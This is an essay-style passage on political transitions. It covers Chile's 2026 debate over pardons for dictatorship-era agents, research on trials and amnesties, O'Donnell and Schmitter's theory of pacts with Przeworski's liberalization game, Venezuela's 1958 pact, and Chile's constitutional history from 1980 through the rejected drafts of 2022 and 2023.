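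Kast could also pardon officers himself. He said in September that he would weigh each request separately and that nobody should die in prison, according to El Mostrador's *Kast desliza la idea de indultos* (2026). The justice ministry received 182 requests between 11 March and 8 October and decided one, which it refused. It would not disclose how many came from people convicted of the dictatorship's crimes, according to La Prensa Austral's *182 condenados esperan el perdón del Presidente Kast* (2026), but such people made 17 of the 23 requests described in CHV Noticias' *De secuestros en dictadura a homicidios*. On 3 December Johannes Kaiser, leader of the right-wing National Libertarian Party, complained that Kast had still not used his power and said he hoped for the pardons by Christmas, according to Cooperativa's *Libertarios* (2026).

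Kaiser's party had sought an amnesty through Congress, but La Tercera's *Ofensiva de libertarios se pone cuesta arriba* reported that the heads of two Senate committees said they would not schedule its bills. The bills would also benefit police convicted over the 2019 protests, during which a policeman shot and blinded one of the two committee heads, Fabiola Campillai.

Meanwhile, the government has helped some convicted agents through less visible decisions. In October El Mostrador's *No eran sólo 56 casos de delitos sexuales* (2026) revealed that the justice ministry had shortened the sentences of two inmates of Punta Peuco, the prison for the dictatorship's agents. Their crimes included torture and kidnapping. Since 2017 the ministry's human rights programme had attended every hearing at which such prisoners asked for release, but it no longer does. ABC Color's *Denuncian la liberación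 de cinco exagentes de Pinochet por "inacción" del Gobierno* (2026) quotes a network of human rights lawyers as saying that at least five have gone free since that change. Two of them, Luis Palacios and Jaime Müller, helped in 1979 to dig up the bodies of murdered farm workers and burn them in a regiment's brick oven. The lawyers call the ministry's inaction a "passive pardon". The ministry answers that no rule prevents it from intervening and that it analyses each case.

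Judges ordered those releases and might have done so even if the ministry had objected, but its withdrawal left the families without the state's support in court. Both prison sentences and amnesties depend on officials' willingness to enforce them.

Opposition deputies tried to impeach the justice minister, Fernando Rabat, over the shortened sentences, most of which belonged to child sex offenders. On 30 November the motion won 75 votes to 69 but failed because nine deputies abstained, according to Cooperativa's *Cámara Baja rechazó la acusación constitucional contra el ministro Fernando Rabat* (2026). Deputies have also proposed a constitutional ban on pardons for crimes against humanity. The ban would need the votes of four-sevenths of the chamber, according to La Tercera's *Indultos presidenciales*.

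### Comparative studies of trials and amnesties

Jack Snyder and Leslie Vinjamuri, in *Trials and Errors* (2003), studied countries that had been through civil war. They argued that trials did little to deter further atrocities and that amnesties worked better where a government was strong enough to enforce the bargain. Kathryn Sikkink and Carrie Booth Walling replied in *The Impact of Human Rights Trials in Latin America* (2007). They compared state violence before and after trials began in 14 countries that had held trials in at least two years, and found that it had fallen in most of them. They also found no case in the region where trials had brought down a democracy. But their comparison did not adequately control for the end of dictatorship, which usually reduces state violence whether or not anyone stands trial.

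Hunjoon Kim and Sikkink's *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries* (2010) covered 100 countries between 1980 and 2004. Countries with more years of prosecutions had less torture, killing and political imprisonment, even after statistical controls for democracy, war and income. Prosecutions in neighbouring countries also seemed to reduce these abuses.

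Tricia Olsen, Leigh Payne and Andrew Reiter reached a different result the same year in *The Justice Balance*, using 91 transitions since 1970. Neither trials nor amnesties made a measurable difference alone, but countries that had used both improved in democracy and human rights. They proposed that amnesties provide stability while trials provide accountability. Argentina and Chile both fit this pattern, but in each country officers or civilians who feared them issued the amnesty, and most of the trials followed once that fear had gone. A statistical model that records only whether a country has had both measures cannot show whether the amnesty did more than delay the trials.

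The two teams later worked together on *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Geoff Dancy and colleagues, 2019), which linked prosecutions to less physical abuse by the state, and amnesties to better protection of civil and political rights. Their earlier disagreement therefore seems to have been partly about what to measure. None of these studies can rule out that governments prosecute when they already control their armies, and that this control explains both the trials and the better record. Argentina between 1985 and 1990 is the clearest evidence of the danger of prosecuting without that control, although its democracy survived all four revolts.

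Most of the studies begin after the rulers have left power, so they cannot show whether the prospect of trial keeps other dictators in office. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright tested this in *Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival* (2015). Prosecutions in neighbouring countries made dictatorships built around one man less likely to democratize, but had no such effect on other dictatorships, whose leaders could expect a party or an army to protect their interests after they left power. Daniel Krcmaric, in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018), found that since Pinochet's arrest in 1998, leaders responsible for atrocities had become much less likely than other leaders to go into exile. A foreign government that offers such a ruler refuge can no longer be sure that its successors, or a court elsewhere, will respect the offer.

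## The 1986 theory of pacts and the case against it

In September 1979, a group of scholars met at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington to compare how authoritarian regimes end. Schmitter wrote in *Speculations about the Prospective Demise of Authoritarian Regimes*, one of the project's early papers, that the question would have seemed "pura fantasia" not long before. The group later studied thirteen cases in Latin America and southern Europe. Its best-known conclusions appear in O'Donnell and Schmitter's *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986), and most later writers on pacts have either developed or attacked them.

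### An opening, an upsurge and a series of pacts

O'Donnell and Schmitter found that every transition they studied began, directly or indirectly, with a serious division inside the regime. Rulers can jail or ignore their opponents while they agree with one another, but once they disagree, some may look for allies outside the regime. Middlebrook's *Notes on Transitions from Authoritarian Rule in Latin America and Latin Europe*, a report on the project's 1980 conference, describes such a division in Greece. Officers split the army when they seized power in 1967. Their leader, Georgios Papadopoulos, tried to liberalize in 1973, and the hard-liner Dimitrios Ioannidis removed him. In 1974 Ioannidis's intervention in Cyprus provoked a Turkish invasion, and the general staff deserted him. Konstantinos Karamanlis, a former prime minister, then returned to restore civilian rule.

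An opening makes dissent less dangerous. Artists and intellectuals usually test the new limits early, and lawyers, human rights groups, unions and neighbourhood associations follow. Sometimes they come together in what O'Donnell and Schmitter called a popular upsurge, when people who had kept silent for years demand democracy in the name of the whole nation. The upsurge pushes soft-liners further than they meant to go and makes a coup look riskier. But it is brief, because the government represses some groups and co-opts others, middle-class sympathizers begin to fear disorder, and many people tire. Once the government calls an election, political parties take the lead, although, as Schmitter later noted, they had seldom done much to bring the regime down.

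Leaders who cannot predict who would win an open contest may prefer to settle the most dangerous questions beforehand. O'Donnell and Schmitter described three kinds of pact, which often follow one another. In a military pact, officers let basic rights return, and opponents promise not to use violence or seek trials for past abuses. In a political pact, party leaders share out offices, agree on electoral rules that protect the weaker parties and keep some policies off the agenda. In an economic pact, such as Spain's at the Moncloa, governments, employers and unions or their allies bargain over wages, prices and welfare. Each pact lowers the stakes of the first elections, since the losers know they will keep their liberty, property or a share of power.

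The book ends by comparing a transition to a chess game with two unusual rules. No player may take the king, which stands for the property of the business class. Players also may not seriously threaten the queen, which stands for the armed forces, because the officers could then kick over the board.

O'Donnell and Schmitter conceded that pacts move a country towards democracy by undemocratic means. A few leaders negotiate, often in private, and leave out people who might refuse the terms or ask for too much. O'Donnell and Schmitter claimed that a pact made a successful transition more likely where leaders could agree on one, but they did not think every successful transition needed one.

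### Przeworski's liberalization game

Adam Przeworski, a political scientist who took part in the project, asked why soft-liners would start a process in which they could lose power. In *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, he classified soft-liners and moderates as people who avoid risk, and hard-liners and radicals as people who disregard it. He also argued that each member of the ruling bloc has to guess how many others will support an opening, because a member who moves alone risks his career, while one who moves with enough colleagues may gain from it.

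In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), Przeworski described liberalization as a game with three moves. Soft-liners decide whether to open the regime. If they do, opponents either accept places in the regime's institutions or keep organizing independently. If opponents organize, soft-liners must either concede a transition or join the hard-liners in repression, which may fail. The values below are illustrative, and higher numbers mean outcomes that a side prefers.

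| Outcome | How it comes about | Value to soft-liners | Value to opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadened dictatorship | Soft-liners open the regime and opponents accept the places on offer | 10 | 6 |
| Status quo | Soft-liners do not open the regime | 8 | 3 |
| Narrowed dictatorship | Opponents organize and repression succeeds | 6 | 1 |
| Transition | Opponents organize and soft-liners concede | 3 | 10 |
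| Insurrection | Opponents organize and repression fails | 0 | 0 |

Solving such a game starts from the last move. Suppose that repression has an 80 per cent chance of success and that both sides know this. If opponents organize, soft-liners get 3 by conceding and 4.8 on average by repressing (80 per cent of 6), so they would repress. Opponents foresee this and accept the places on offer, which give them 6, because organizing would give them only 0.8 on average. Soft-liners foresee that too, and they open the regime because doing so gives them 10 instead of 8. The game ends in a broadened dictatorship.

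If repression has only a 30 per cent chance of success, it is worth 1.8 to the soft-liners, who would get 3 by conceding. They would therefore concede, so opponents would organize. The soft-liners can see that an opening would leave them with 3, so they don't open the regime and keep the 8 they already have. With these values, soft-liners would concede rather than repress whenever the chance of success is below 50 per cent.

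When everyone is well informed, the regime either broadens itself or stays the same, and there is no transition. *Democratic Transitions*, a set of course notes on the textbook version of the game, gives the same two solutions, one for a weak opposition and one for a strong one. Soft-liners with these preferences end up with a transition only if somebody makes a mistake.

Soft-liners may overestimate their ability to repress. Suppose they put the chance of successful repression at 80 per cent, while their opponents correctly put it at 30. The soft-liners open the regime and expect their opponents to accept, but the opponents organize. As the crowds grow and some policemen refuse orders, the soft-liners lower their estimate and concede. They end up with a payoff of 3 when they could have kept 8. If they instead hold to their estimate and repress, there is a 70 per cent chance of an insurrection.

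Soft-liners may also know that they are weak but expect their opponents to be too frightened to test them. Opening the regime then brings them 10 if the opponents accept and 3 if they do not, while keeping it closed brings a certain 8. Opening is the better choice if they are more than 71 per cent sure that their opponents will accept. After years of censorship they have little evidence for such confidence, but the people around them are unlikely to tell them so.

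Opponents can also make the mistake of organizing because they expect concessions. If the soft-liners then repress them successfully, the hard-liners end up stronger than before. *Democracy and the Market* lists Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Poland in 1981 among the breakdowns of authoritarian rule that were reversed. A transition can also happen because some soft-liners secretly want one. If such an official values a transition at 9, opening the regime is better for him than the status quo whatever the opponents do.

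Daniel Treisman's *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) examined democratizations since 1800 and concluded that in about two-thirds of them the rulers had been trying to keep power and had blundered. Some called elections or started wars that they lost, and others began limited reforms that they could not control. The proportion depends on how well historians can tell what rulers intended, and rulers who lose power have reason to claim afterwards that they meant to give it up.

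### Why moderates and soft-liners find it hard to agree

Przeworski used another game to model the stage after the opening. Soft-liners choose whether to side with the hard-liners or the moderates, and moderates choose whether to side with the radicals or the soft-liners. Each cell below lists the soft-liners' ranking of the outcome first and the moderates' second, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | Moderates side with radicals | Moderates side with soft-liners |
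|---|---|---|
| Soft-liners side with hard-liners | The old regime survives unchanged (2, 1) | The old regime survives with some concessions (4, 2) |
| Soft-liners side with moderates | Democracy without guarantees (1, 4) | Democracy with guarantees (3, 3) |

The soft-liners do better by staying with the hard-liners whatever the moderates do, so the old regime survives with concessions. A democracy with guarantees would be nearly as good for the soft-liners and better for the moderates, but the soft-liners cannot risk it, because the moderates would be tempted to drop the guarantees once they had democracy.

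A pact becomes possible if two things change. Soft-liners must expect to do well enough in elections to prefer a democracy with guarantees to a dictatorship with concessions. Moderates must also prefer to keep their promise, either because the radicals have accepted the guarantees or because breaking the promise would bring a coup. Spain met both conditions in 1977, when Suárez expected to win the election and the Communists had accepted the monarchy.

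Other scholars doubted that anyone could learn much from such games. At a 1987 meeting, O'Donnell said they were aids to thought and no substitute for field work. Schmitter objected that they assume fixed players, while people in a new democracy are still working out which group they belong to (Power and Powers 1988, *Issues in the Consolidation of Democracy in Latin America and Southern Europe*). Hermansson (1992), in *Democratization of Eastern Europe*, accepted the method. He paired different types of regime and opposition in a simple game of compromise and confrontation, and found that a compromise was stable only if both sides already preferred democracy to ruling alone. Compromise can also last if the players meet repeatedly and punish each other's breaches. Hermansson thought that people who behaved this way were in effect democrats willing to defend their system, but Rustow would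 have said that they were still learning to be democrats.

Hermansson also suggested that the game changes over time because both sides at first believe that the regime would win an open conflict, and later both believe that it would lose. In Przeworski's game, this corresponds to a fall in the chance that repression succeeds. Neither author's model explains why that chance falls.

### Mass actors in Huntington's claim and Karl's typology

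Samuel Huntington had drawn a similar view of crowds from history. Huntington (1984), in *Will More Countries Become Democratic?*, observed that "democratic regimes that last have seldom, if ever, been instituted by mass popular actors". He wrote this ten years into a period in which, by his own later count, more than thirty countries moved from authoritarian to democratic government by 1990. Few of those democracies were old enough in 1984 to count as lasting, so his evidence came mostly from earlier transitions. In 1990 Terry Karl, Schmitter's co-author, made the narrower claim that no stable democracy had yet come from a transition in which mass actors gained control, even briefly, over the traditional ruling classes.

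Karl's *Getting to Democracy* (1991) described the likely results of each of the four modes of transition that she and Schmitter had distinguished.

| Mode | Who shapes it | Means | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposition | Elites | Force | A conservative democracy in which the dominant power keeps wide privileges |
| Pact | Elites | Compromise | A "corporatist" democracy, in which organized interests bargain with the state |
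| Reform | Masses | Compromise | A competitive democracy under majority rule |
| Revolution | Masses | Force | Long-lasting rule by the victors, as in Mexico after 1929 and Cuba after 1959 |

The result for revolutions comes from Karl and Schmitter's related work on Latin America. A country can change modes during its transition. Karl classified Poland as a case of reform when the Solidarity trade union arose, near a pact in 1981, imposition when the army cracked down, a pact in 1989, and reform again after that year's election. She expected democracies in which no mode ever dominated to be the least durable.

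Reform had the worst record in Latin America, where armies frequently overthrew reformist governments. But Karl attributed part of this to the Cold War, when opponents of mass movements identified them with communism and the Soviet Union, as in Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973. If these democracies fell because armies and foreign governments feared their supporters, their failure does not show that mass movements are bad at founding democracies. Karl expected reform to have a better chance after the Cold War. In *Mass Mobilization and the Durability of New Democracies* (2017), Kadivar tested Huntington's claim on 112 young democracies and found the opposite.

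Portugal is also a difficult case for both claims, because its democracy has lasted fifty years since the mass seizures of 1975. A defender of Karl could answer that she was writing about Latin America, or that the defeat of the far left in November 1975 made Portuguese democracy safe.

### The objections to pacts

Critics of pacts objected mainly that they excluded most citizens from the bargain. Przeworski himself warned that party leaders and the heads of large associations might form a cartel to keep newcomers out. Karl agreed that pacts are "inherently undemocratic" because they take some questions away from voters, but she did not think elections could replace them. Politicians have to agree on rules before they can hold an election, and the likely losers need some assurance that they will be able to compete again. This is a good defence of pacts on an electoral law or a bill of rights,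 but a weaker one of pacts on property or wages, which voters could decide later. Karl noted that the later pacts of a transition are often about matters like property and wages.

Karl's main worry was that pacts would "freeze" a democracy. A guarantee that persuades landowners or officers to allow elections can also stop an elected government from ever reducing inequality. At the 1987 meeting, according to Power and Powers, she counted Venezuela, Costa Rica, Uruguay, Brazil and the Dominican Republic as frozen democracies. Samuel Valenzuela, a sociologist, agreed that what helps a transition may harm the democracy that follows. He recommended dismantling the pacts afterwards, which he called "burning what was once adored". Juan Linz, a political scientist, warned that informal privileges, which may fade with practice, would be easier to dismantle than privileges written into law.

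The transitions of the 1970s and 1980s only partly support Linz. Portugal's Council of the Revolution lost its constitutional powers within six years, and the formal privileges of Uruguay's commanders lapsed even sooner, but the commanders' immunity, which their agreement had never mentioned, lasted for decades. How long a privilege lasts seems to depend more on the strength of the people who benefit than on whether anyone wrote it down. Uruguay's later record also fits poorly with the idea that frozen democracies are fragile.

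Critics also charge that pacts demobilize people, because leaders who sign must restrain their followers. Soto Carmona found that unions in Spain lost public support after the Moncloa Pacts. But O'Donnell and Schmitter held that the popular upsurge is always brief, so protest might have declined anyway. To show that a pact caused the decline, a researcher would need to compare the country with similar ones whose leaders signed no pact.

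The project's choice of cases made such comparisons difficult. Critics have said that it studied a few successes and drew rules from them, which is only partly fair. Middlebrook lists seven relatively successful transitions among the thirteen cases: Colombia, Greece, Italy, Peru, Portugal, Spain and Venezuela. Brazil and Mexico were liberalizing under authoritarian rule, Nicaragua had just had a revolution, and Argentina, Bolivia and Chile were failed attempts or continuing dictatorships. The outcomes therefore varied, but the organizers deliberately took all the cases from one broad culture area. They also studied mostly regimes that had tried to open. Rulers also quarrel in dictatorships that survive, so a study of openings cannot show how often a split leads to one. Schmitter later cited an index that listed 53 continuing autocracies alongside 75 attempts at democratization, and a fair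 test would need both groups.

Participants at the 1987 meeting disagreed about the remedy. Schmitter advised against comparing more than two countries at a time because Latin America and southern Europe differed so much. Valenzuela replied that comparing only pairs would give a distorted picture, and wanted to include every country to which a question applied.

Przeworski has acknowledged that both the 1986 volumes and his own 1991 book drew criticism for neglecting the long-term causes of transitions. In *Democratization Revisited*, a Social Science Research Council retrospective, he recalled that scholars had wanted above all to stop the killing and were ready to compromise. He now thinks that slow changes must alter the dictator's payoffs until a negotiated solution becomes possible. In the liberalization game, those changes would have to explain why soft-liners value the status quo at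 8 rather than, say, 2.

### Venezuela's pact of 1958

Venezuela provides the longest record for testing these arguments. Its largest party, Acción Democrática (AD), had governed almost alone from 1945 until the army overthrew it in 1948. In January 1958 a general strike and a military revolt drove out the dictator, Marcos Pérez Jiménez. On 31 October, AD's leaders met those of the Christian democratic party COPEI and the smaller URD at Punto Fijo, the Caracas house of COPEI's leader, Rafael Caldera. They agreed to respect the result of the coming election, to defend the new government against a coup and to share cabinet posts whoever won. On the eve of the December vote, the presidential candidates also signed a common economic and social programme. The three parties left out the Communists, who had helped to organize the resistance to Pérez Jiménez.

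AD's Rómulo Betancourt won the presidency with 49 per cent of the vote. Karl stresses that his party did not use all the power this gave it, but let competitors control some ministries and parts of the labour unions. She also rejects the idea that leaders can make a pact only if they already command strong organizations. Venezuela had few such organizations in 1958, and its leaders built up their followings while they bargained.

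The pact did much of what its signatories wanted. It protected officers and property owners well enough that they did not bring down the democracy, and Betancourt survived several military revolts. In 1969 AD handed the presidency to Caldera after losing a close election. In the 1970s, when soldiers ruled most of South America, Venezuelans were still voting their governments out. But the exclusion helped drive the Communists and a breakaway group from AD's youth wing to take up arms against the government in the early 1960s, although the example of the Cuban revolution also encouraged them.

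The written agreement covered only the first presidential term, and URD left the coalition in 1960. But leaders kept settling matters among themselves and paid for their bargains with oil revenue. In 1988 the candidates of AD and COPEI took 93 per cent of the presidential vote between them. Two months later the new government raised fuel prices and bus fares, riots broke out in Caracas, and troops killed hundreds of people. Lieutenant Colonel Hugo Chávez led a failed coup in 1992, and the two parties' share of the presidential vote halved the next year. In December 1998 they abandoned their own candidates days before the election to back Chávez's strongest opponent, but Chávez won with 56 per cent after promising to replace the old system. A year later voters approved his new constitution.

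Karl had called Venezuela a frozen democracy two years before the riots, which makes her prediction that such democracies would break down look stronger. Yet the parties had opened up part of the system by then, and Venezuelans first elected their state governors directly in 1989. Oil prices had also collapsed, and incomes had been falling for a decade, which would have hurt any governing parties.

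Colombia's two main parties made a much stricter pact than Venezuela's at the end of the 1950s, taking turns in the presidency until 1974 regardless of how people voted. Colombia suffered decades of guerrilla war, but its elected governments survived, so exclusion and freezing are not enough on their own to destroy a democracy. Venezuela's pact therefore explains the survival of its democracy in the 1960s better than the breakdown forty years after the founding. By excluding newcomers for so long, Venezuela's parties did make it easier for an outsider with a record of plotting to present himself as the alternative. Voters elected him president, and he went on to weaken the courts and other checks on his power.

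### Schmitter's later view

A quarter of a century later, Schmitter still thought that uncertainty and leaders' choices set transitions apart from normal politics. But he found that uncertainty had been greatest in the earliest cases, above all Portugal, and had diminished afterwards. He suggested that politicians had learned from one another, since Spain's success encouraged imitation in Uruguay, Poland, Hungary and South Africa. Pacted and imposed transitions had also become more common, which he and O'Donnell had not predicted, and both kinds give politicians an early idea of the new rules.

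He offered two further reasons for the shift. Dictators had become better at suppressing revolts but still could not prevent factions among themselves. Their conservative supporters had also noticed that the new democracies elsewhere posed little threat to them. This second reason supports the critics as much as the theory, since it means pacts may have spread partly because they changed so little.

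Schmitter also thought that he and O'Donnell had underestimated how effectively foreign governments and organizations would reward democrats and punish would-be dictators. He saw signs of gradual decline in a few of their original cases. He also acknowledged that the trend towards pacts might already have reversed in the Arab uprisings, all of which began with enormous crowds.

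## Chile since 1988: rules left behind by a dictatorship

Chile's democracy began under a constitution that General Augusto Pinochet's junta had imposed in 1980, a decade before the junta gave up power. In 1988 Pinochet lost a vote that the constitution required. The constitution is still in force, although Congress has removed most of the clauses that shielded the army and the political right from elected majorities.

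### Why the junta set a date for a plebiscite

A commission of eight lawyers began work on a new constitution within days of the 1973 coup and met in private for five years. The junta settled the final text in August 1980 and put it to a vote on 11 September. Parties were illegal, there was no electoral roll, and the government chose the people who counted the votes. It announced that 67 per cent had approved.

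Scholars give different reasons why the junta wanted a constitution when it already had complete control. Montes and Vial (2005), in *The Constitution-Building Process in Chile*, suggest that force and a growing economy would not keep the regime legitimate forever, and that judges and investors wanted a legal basis for its acts. Robert Barros, in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002), stresses rivalry inside the junta. All four commanders had to agree on legislation, and the heads of the navy, air force and police had reasons to want rules that limited Pinochet too.

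Pinochet had wanted to stay in power for 16 years. The final text of the 1980 constitution gave him eight, after which the junta would name a single candidate for the next eight years and voters would accept or reject him. If they rejected him, the government would have to hold open elections about a year later.

### From street protest to the ballot

Opponents first tried to bring Pinochet down before 1988. An economic collapse in 1981 and 1982 left about 30 per cent of the workforce unemployed, and in May 1983 the copper miners' union called a national day of protest. Similar days followed almost every month. The government opened talks with moderate politicians but also sent 18,000 soldiers into the streets of Santiago that August, and it declared a state of siege in 1984. In September 1986 communist guerrillas ambushed Pinochet's motorcade and killed five of his guards, but he escaped.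 The economy was growing again by then, and no part of the armed forces had broken with him.

The opposition parties then had to decide whether to take part in the plebiscite, which would mean working within a constitution they considered illegitimate. Patricio Aylwin, a Christian Democrat, had proposed in 1984 that they stop arguing about whether the constitution was legitimate and treat it as a fact. Most of the parties accepted this view after 1986, and seventeen of them formed a coalition, the Concertación, to campaign for a "No". The Communists continued to advocate rebellion until shortly before the vote.

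The Constitutional Tribunal, whose members all owed their seats to the regime, made the 1988 plebiscite fairer than the junta had planned. In 1985 the junta proposed an independent electoral court only for the later congressional elections, as the wording of the constitution allowed. The judges ruled that the plebiscite needed one as well. The junta also had to open a new electoral roll, and about nine in ten eligible Chileans registered. The mass mobilization that defeated Pinochet therefore consisted largely of persuading people to register, vote and watch the count.

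On 5 October 1988 the "No" won 56 per cent of the valid votes, and nearly 98 per cent of registered voters took part. Opposition volunteers ran their own count, so the government could not easily have falsified the result. The air force commander, General Fernando Matthei, told reporters that night that the "No" had won, before the government admitted it. By Matthei's later account, Pinochet asked the junta for emergency powers and the other commanders refused.

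Montes and Vial give further reasons why Pinochet accepted defeat. He had expected to win, and had spent eight years telling Chileans that everyone must obey the constitution. The United States now wanted him gone, and Chile, whose economy depended on exports, could not risk sanctions.

### The bargain of 1989

The opposition had won the 1988 plebiscite, but Pinochet still commanded the army and would govern until March 1990. Opposition leaders did not call for his resignation. They wanted to change the constitution before he left, because until then amendments needed approval only from the four members of the junta and from voters in a referendum. Afterward, amendments would need large majorities in both chambers of Congress and, for some chapters, the approval of two successive Congresses.

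Pinochet at first wanted no changes to the constitution. But the larger right-wing party, National Renewal (RN), would soon have to compete for votes and did not want to defend the constitution's harshest clauses. In January 1989 RN and the Concertación each named experts to a joint commission of ten, which changed its meeting places to avoid journalists. In April it proposed abolishing the appointed senators and electing Congress by proportional representation. The government's counter-offer did not change the Senate, and the Concertación rejected it. RN then suggested adding elected senators to reduce the weight of the appointed ones, and the parties agreed to this at the end of May.

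Moderates in the government also had a technical argument for bargaining. Changing the protected chapters required the votes of two Congresses, but the chapter on amendments was not protected. A future Congress could have rewritten the amendment procedure with a three-fifths majority and then changed the protected chapters. Country Studies' *The Constitutional Reforms of 1989* reports that the interior minister, Carlos Cáceres, threatened to resign when Pinochet balked at important reforms, and that other junta commanders backed Cáceres.

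| What the opposition gained | What the military and the right gained |
|---|---|
| An end to the ban on parties because of their ideas, which had targeted Marxists | A referendum majority for the constitution as a whole |
| 38 elected senators instead of 26, alongside the nine appointed ones | The appointed senators stayed |
| One more civilian on the National Security Council, which gave four civilians and four commanders | A law on the armed forces that Congress could change only with four-sevenths of its members |
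| No need for two successive Congresses to amend the constitution | A two-thirds requirement for the most important chapters, including the one on amendments |
| An end to the president's power to dissolve the lower house | A first presidential term of only four years, without re-election |

About 91 per cent of valid votes approved the package on 30 July. Heiss and Navia (2007), in *You Win Some, You Lose Some*, describe it as a trade in which the military gave up restrictions on parties in return for autonomy. They point out that the opposition could accept or refuse the final proposals but not change them. They judge that the package left the armed forces more independent of civilians than the original 1980 text would have made them.

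Montes and Vial think the Concertación could have won more concessions. Pinochet probably lacked the support to stop the transition, but nobody could be sure, and the Concertación's leaders were afraid. They also expected to govern and wanted low inflation and continued investment. If the Senate blocked expensive promises, they could blame it for their failure to deliver.

### How the enclaves worked

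Aylwin won the presidency in December 1989 with 55 per cent of the vote, and the Concertación won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats. The outgoing regime filled the nine appointed seats before the chamber met, which left the new coalition with 22 of 47 seats and no majority. The constitution reserved four of the appointed seats for former commanders of the army, navy, air force and police. Former presidents who had served six years became senators for life, and Pinochet claimed his seat on that basis in 1998.

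The regime also replaced Chile's old proportional system with one in which every district elected two members. Parties formed lists of two candidates. The leading list won both seats only if its candidates together received more than twice the next list's total. Otherwise, the top two lists won one seat each.

When two lists share all the votes, the larger must win more than twice the smaller's vote to take both seats. A split of 66 per cent to 34 therefore gives each list one seat, but 67 to 33 gives the larger list both. Any list with between a third and two-thirds of the vote wins exactly one seat. The right could expect such a share almost everywhere, since Pinochet had won 44 per cent in 1988 and the government drew the districts after seeing those results.

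The 1989 Senate race in western Santiago shows how this worked. The Concertación's candidates, Andrés Zaldívar and Ricardo Lagos, each won about 31 per cent of the vote, while the two candidates of the right won about 33 per cent together. Because the Concertación's combined 62 per cent was less than twice the right's share, each list won one seat. Lagos lost to Jaime Guzmán, who had 17 per cent of the vote and had helped to draft the 1980 constitution. The distortion was smaller across the country, because the system guaranteed any strong list half the seats in a district, and the Concertación could benefit from this too. In 1989 the right won 40 per cent of the seats in the lower house with 34 per cent of the vote. Parties outside the two big coalitions suffered most, and the Communists won no seats until 2009, when the Concertación let them join its lists.

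Supermajority requirements protected the laws that the dictatorship had already passed. Changing "organic constitutional laws", which covered subjects such as the armed forces, the central bank, elections and education, required the votes of four-sevenths of the members of each chamber. In 1990 that meant 69 deputies and 27 senators, and the Concertación had 69 deputies and 22 senators. The dictatorship published its education law on 10 March 1990, its last full day in office. Congress replaced that law only in 2009, after huge demonstrations by secondary school students and an agreement with the right.

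The president could not dismiss the military and police chiefs during their four-year terms without the consent of the National Security Council, where the commanders held half the votes. In 1994 President Eduardo Frei asked the police chief, General Rodolfo Stange, to resign after a judge accused him of obstructing an inquiry into the murder of three Communists. Stange refused and stayed until the following year. The law on the armed forces also kept their budget from falling below its 1989 level in real terms.

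The copper fund gave the armed forces money on top of that budget. A 1958 law had reserved part of copper revenue for weapons, and Pinochet's government changed it to give the armed forces 10 per cent of the value of exports by Codelco, the state copper company, with a guaranteed minimum. Congress did not vote on this money, and the text of the law was secret. When copper prices rose after 2003, the fund brought in far more than planners had foreseen, and army officers later went on trial for stealing from it.

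### Why the right gave the enclaves up

Montes and Vial count at least four attempts by the Aylwin and Frei governments to remove the enclaves. All failed for lack of votes from the right. The enclaves disappeared one at a time, as their beneficiaries lost interest in them.

| Year | What Congress removed |
|---|---|
| 2005 | The appointed and lifetime senators, the commanders' protection from dismissal and the National Security Council's independent powers |
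| 2015 | The two-seat electoral system, in favour of proportional representation in districts of three to eight deputies |
| 2019 | The copper fund |
| 2022 | The three-fifths and two-thirds thresholds for amending the constitution, which became four-sevenths |
| 2023 | The four-sevenths threshold for organic laws, which became a majority of all members |

In 2000 senators of RN and the Independent Democratic Union (UDI), the party closest to Pinochet, proposed abolishing the appointed senators. After ten years of elected presidents, the next appointments would probably have favoured the centre-left. The right also had more reason to distance itself from Pinochet after his arrest in London. The electoral system lasted longer because it still gave each of the two coalitions nearly half of Congress. President Michelle Bachelet's government replaced it, with help from a few deputies and senators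 from the right, after her coalition won a larger majority in 2013. The reform also enlarged the lower house from 120 to 155 members, so fewer incumbents had to fear for their seats.

### The uprising and the agreement of November 2019

On 18 October 2019, secondary school students protesting a 30-peso fare rise by jumping the turnstiles in Santiago's metro set off the largest uprising since the dictatorship. Rioters burned metro stations and supermarkets, and President Sebastián Piñera sent the army into the streets. A week later more than a million people marched in Santiago. They complained of low pensions, debt and the cost of health care, and many came to demand a new constitution. About 30 people died during the unrest, and police pellets and tear gas canisters injured the eyes of hundreds.

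After a general strike and a night of violence on 12 November, party leaders negotiated in the Congress building in Santiago until the early hours of the 15th. Their agreement promised a referendum on whether to write a new constitution and who should write it, and another on the finished text. The right-wing parties, the Socialists and part of the newer left signed, but the Communists refused. Gabriel Boric, a left-wing deputy, signed without his party's approval.

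The right obtained a rule that two-thirds of the drafting body must approve every article, and the left obtained a "blank page", meaning that the 1980 text would not apply by default where the drafters disagreed. For thirty years a blocking minority had preserved Pinochet's rules, but in the new body it could only keep an article out, which left the matter to ordinary law. The crowds had forced the parties to negotiate over replacing the constitution, something no party had achieved alone, but a few politicians set the procedure overnight. This is close to the sequence that O'Donnell and Schmitter described, except that it came thirty years after the transition.

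### Two rejected constitutions

| Vote | Result | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2020: write a new constitution? | 78 per cent in favour | 51 per cent |
| 4 September 2022: approve the Constitutional Convention's draft? | 62 per cent against | 86 per cent |
| 17 December 2023: approve the Constitutional Council's draft? | 56 per cent against | 84 per cent |

In 2020 voters also chose an elected convention over one in which members of Congress would hold half the seats. Chileans elected its 155 members in May 2021, with equal numbers of men and women and 17 seats for indigenous peoples. Independents did well. The right won only 37 seats, 15 short of the third it needed to block an article, so the left could write the text without the right's votes. The draft defined Chile as a "plurinational" state, gave indigenous peoples their own courts, replaced the Senate with a weaker regional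 chamber and guaranteed a long list of social rights.

One explanation for the defeat is compulsory voting, which applied in 2022 but not in 2020. It brought in millions of people who seldom voted and had less interest in the project. But votes in favor also fell, from about 5.9 million to 4.9 million, so many who had wanted a new constitution must have disliked this one or stayed away. Voters polled afterward cited the plurinational state and distrust of the convention's members, one of whom had invented a cancer diagnosis, as reasons for rejecting the draft. Opponents also spread false claims, for instance that the state would seize people's homes. Boric, president since March, campaigned for the draft, and his government's unpopularity hurt its chances. These causes overlapped, and surveys cannot cleanly separate them.

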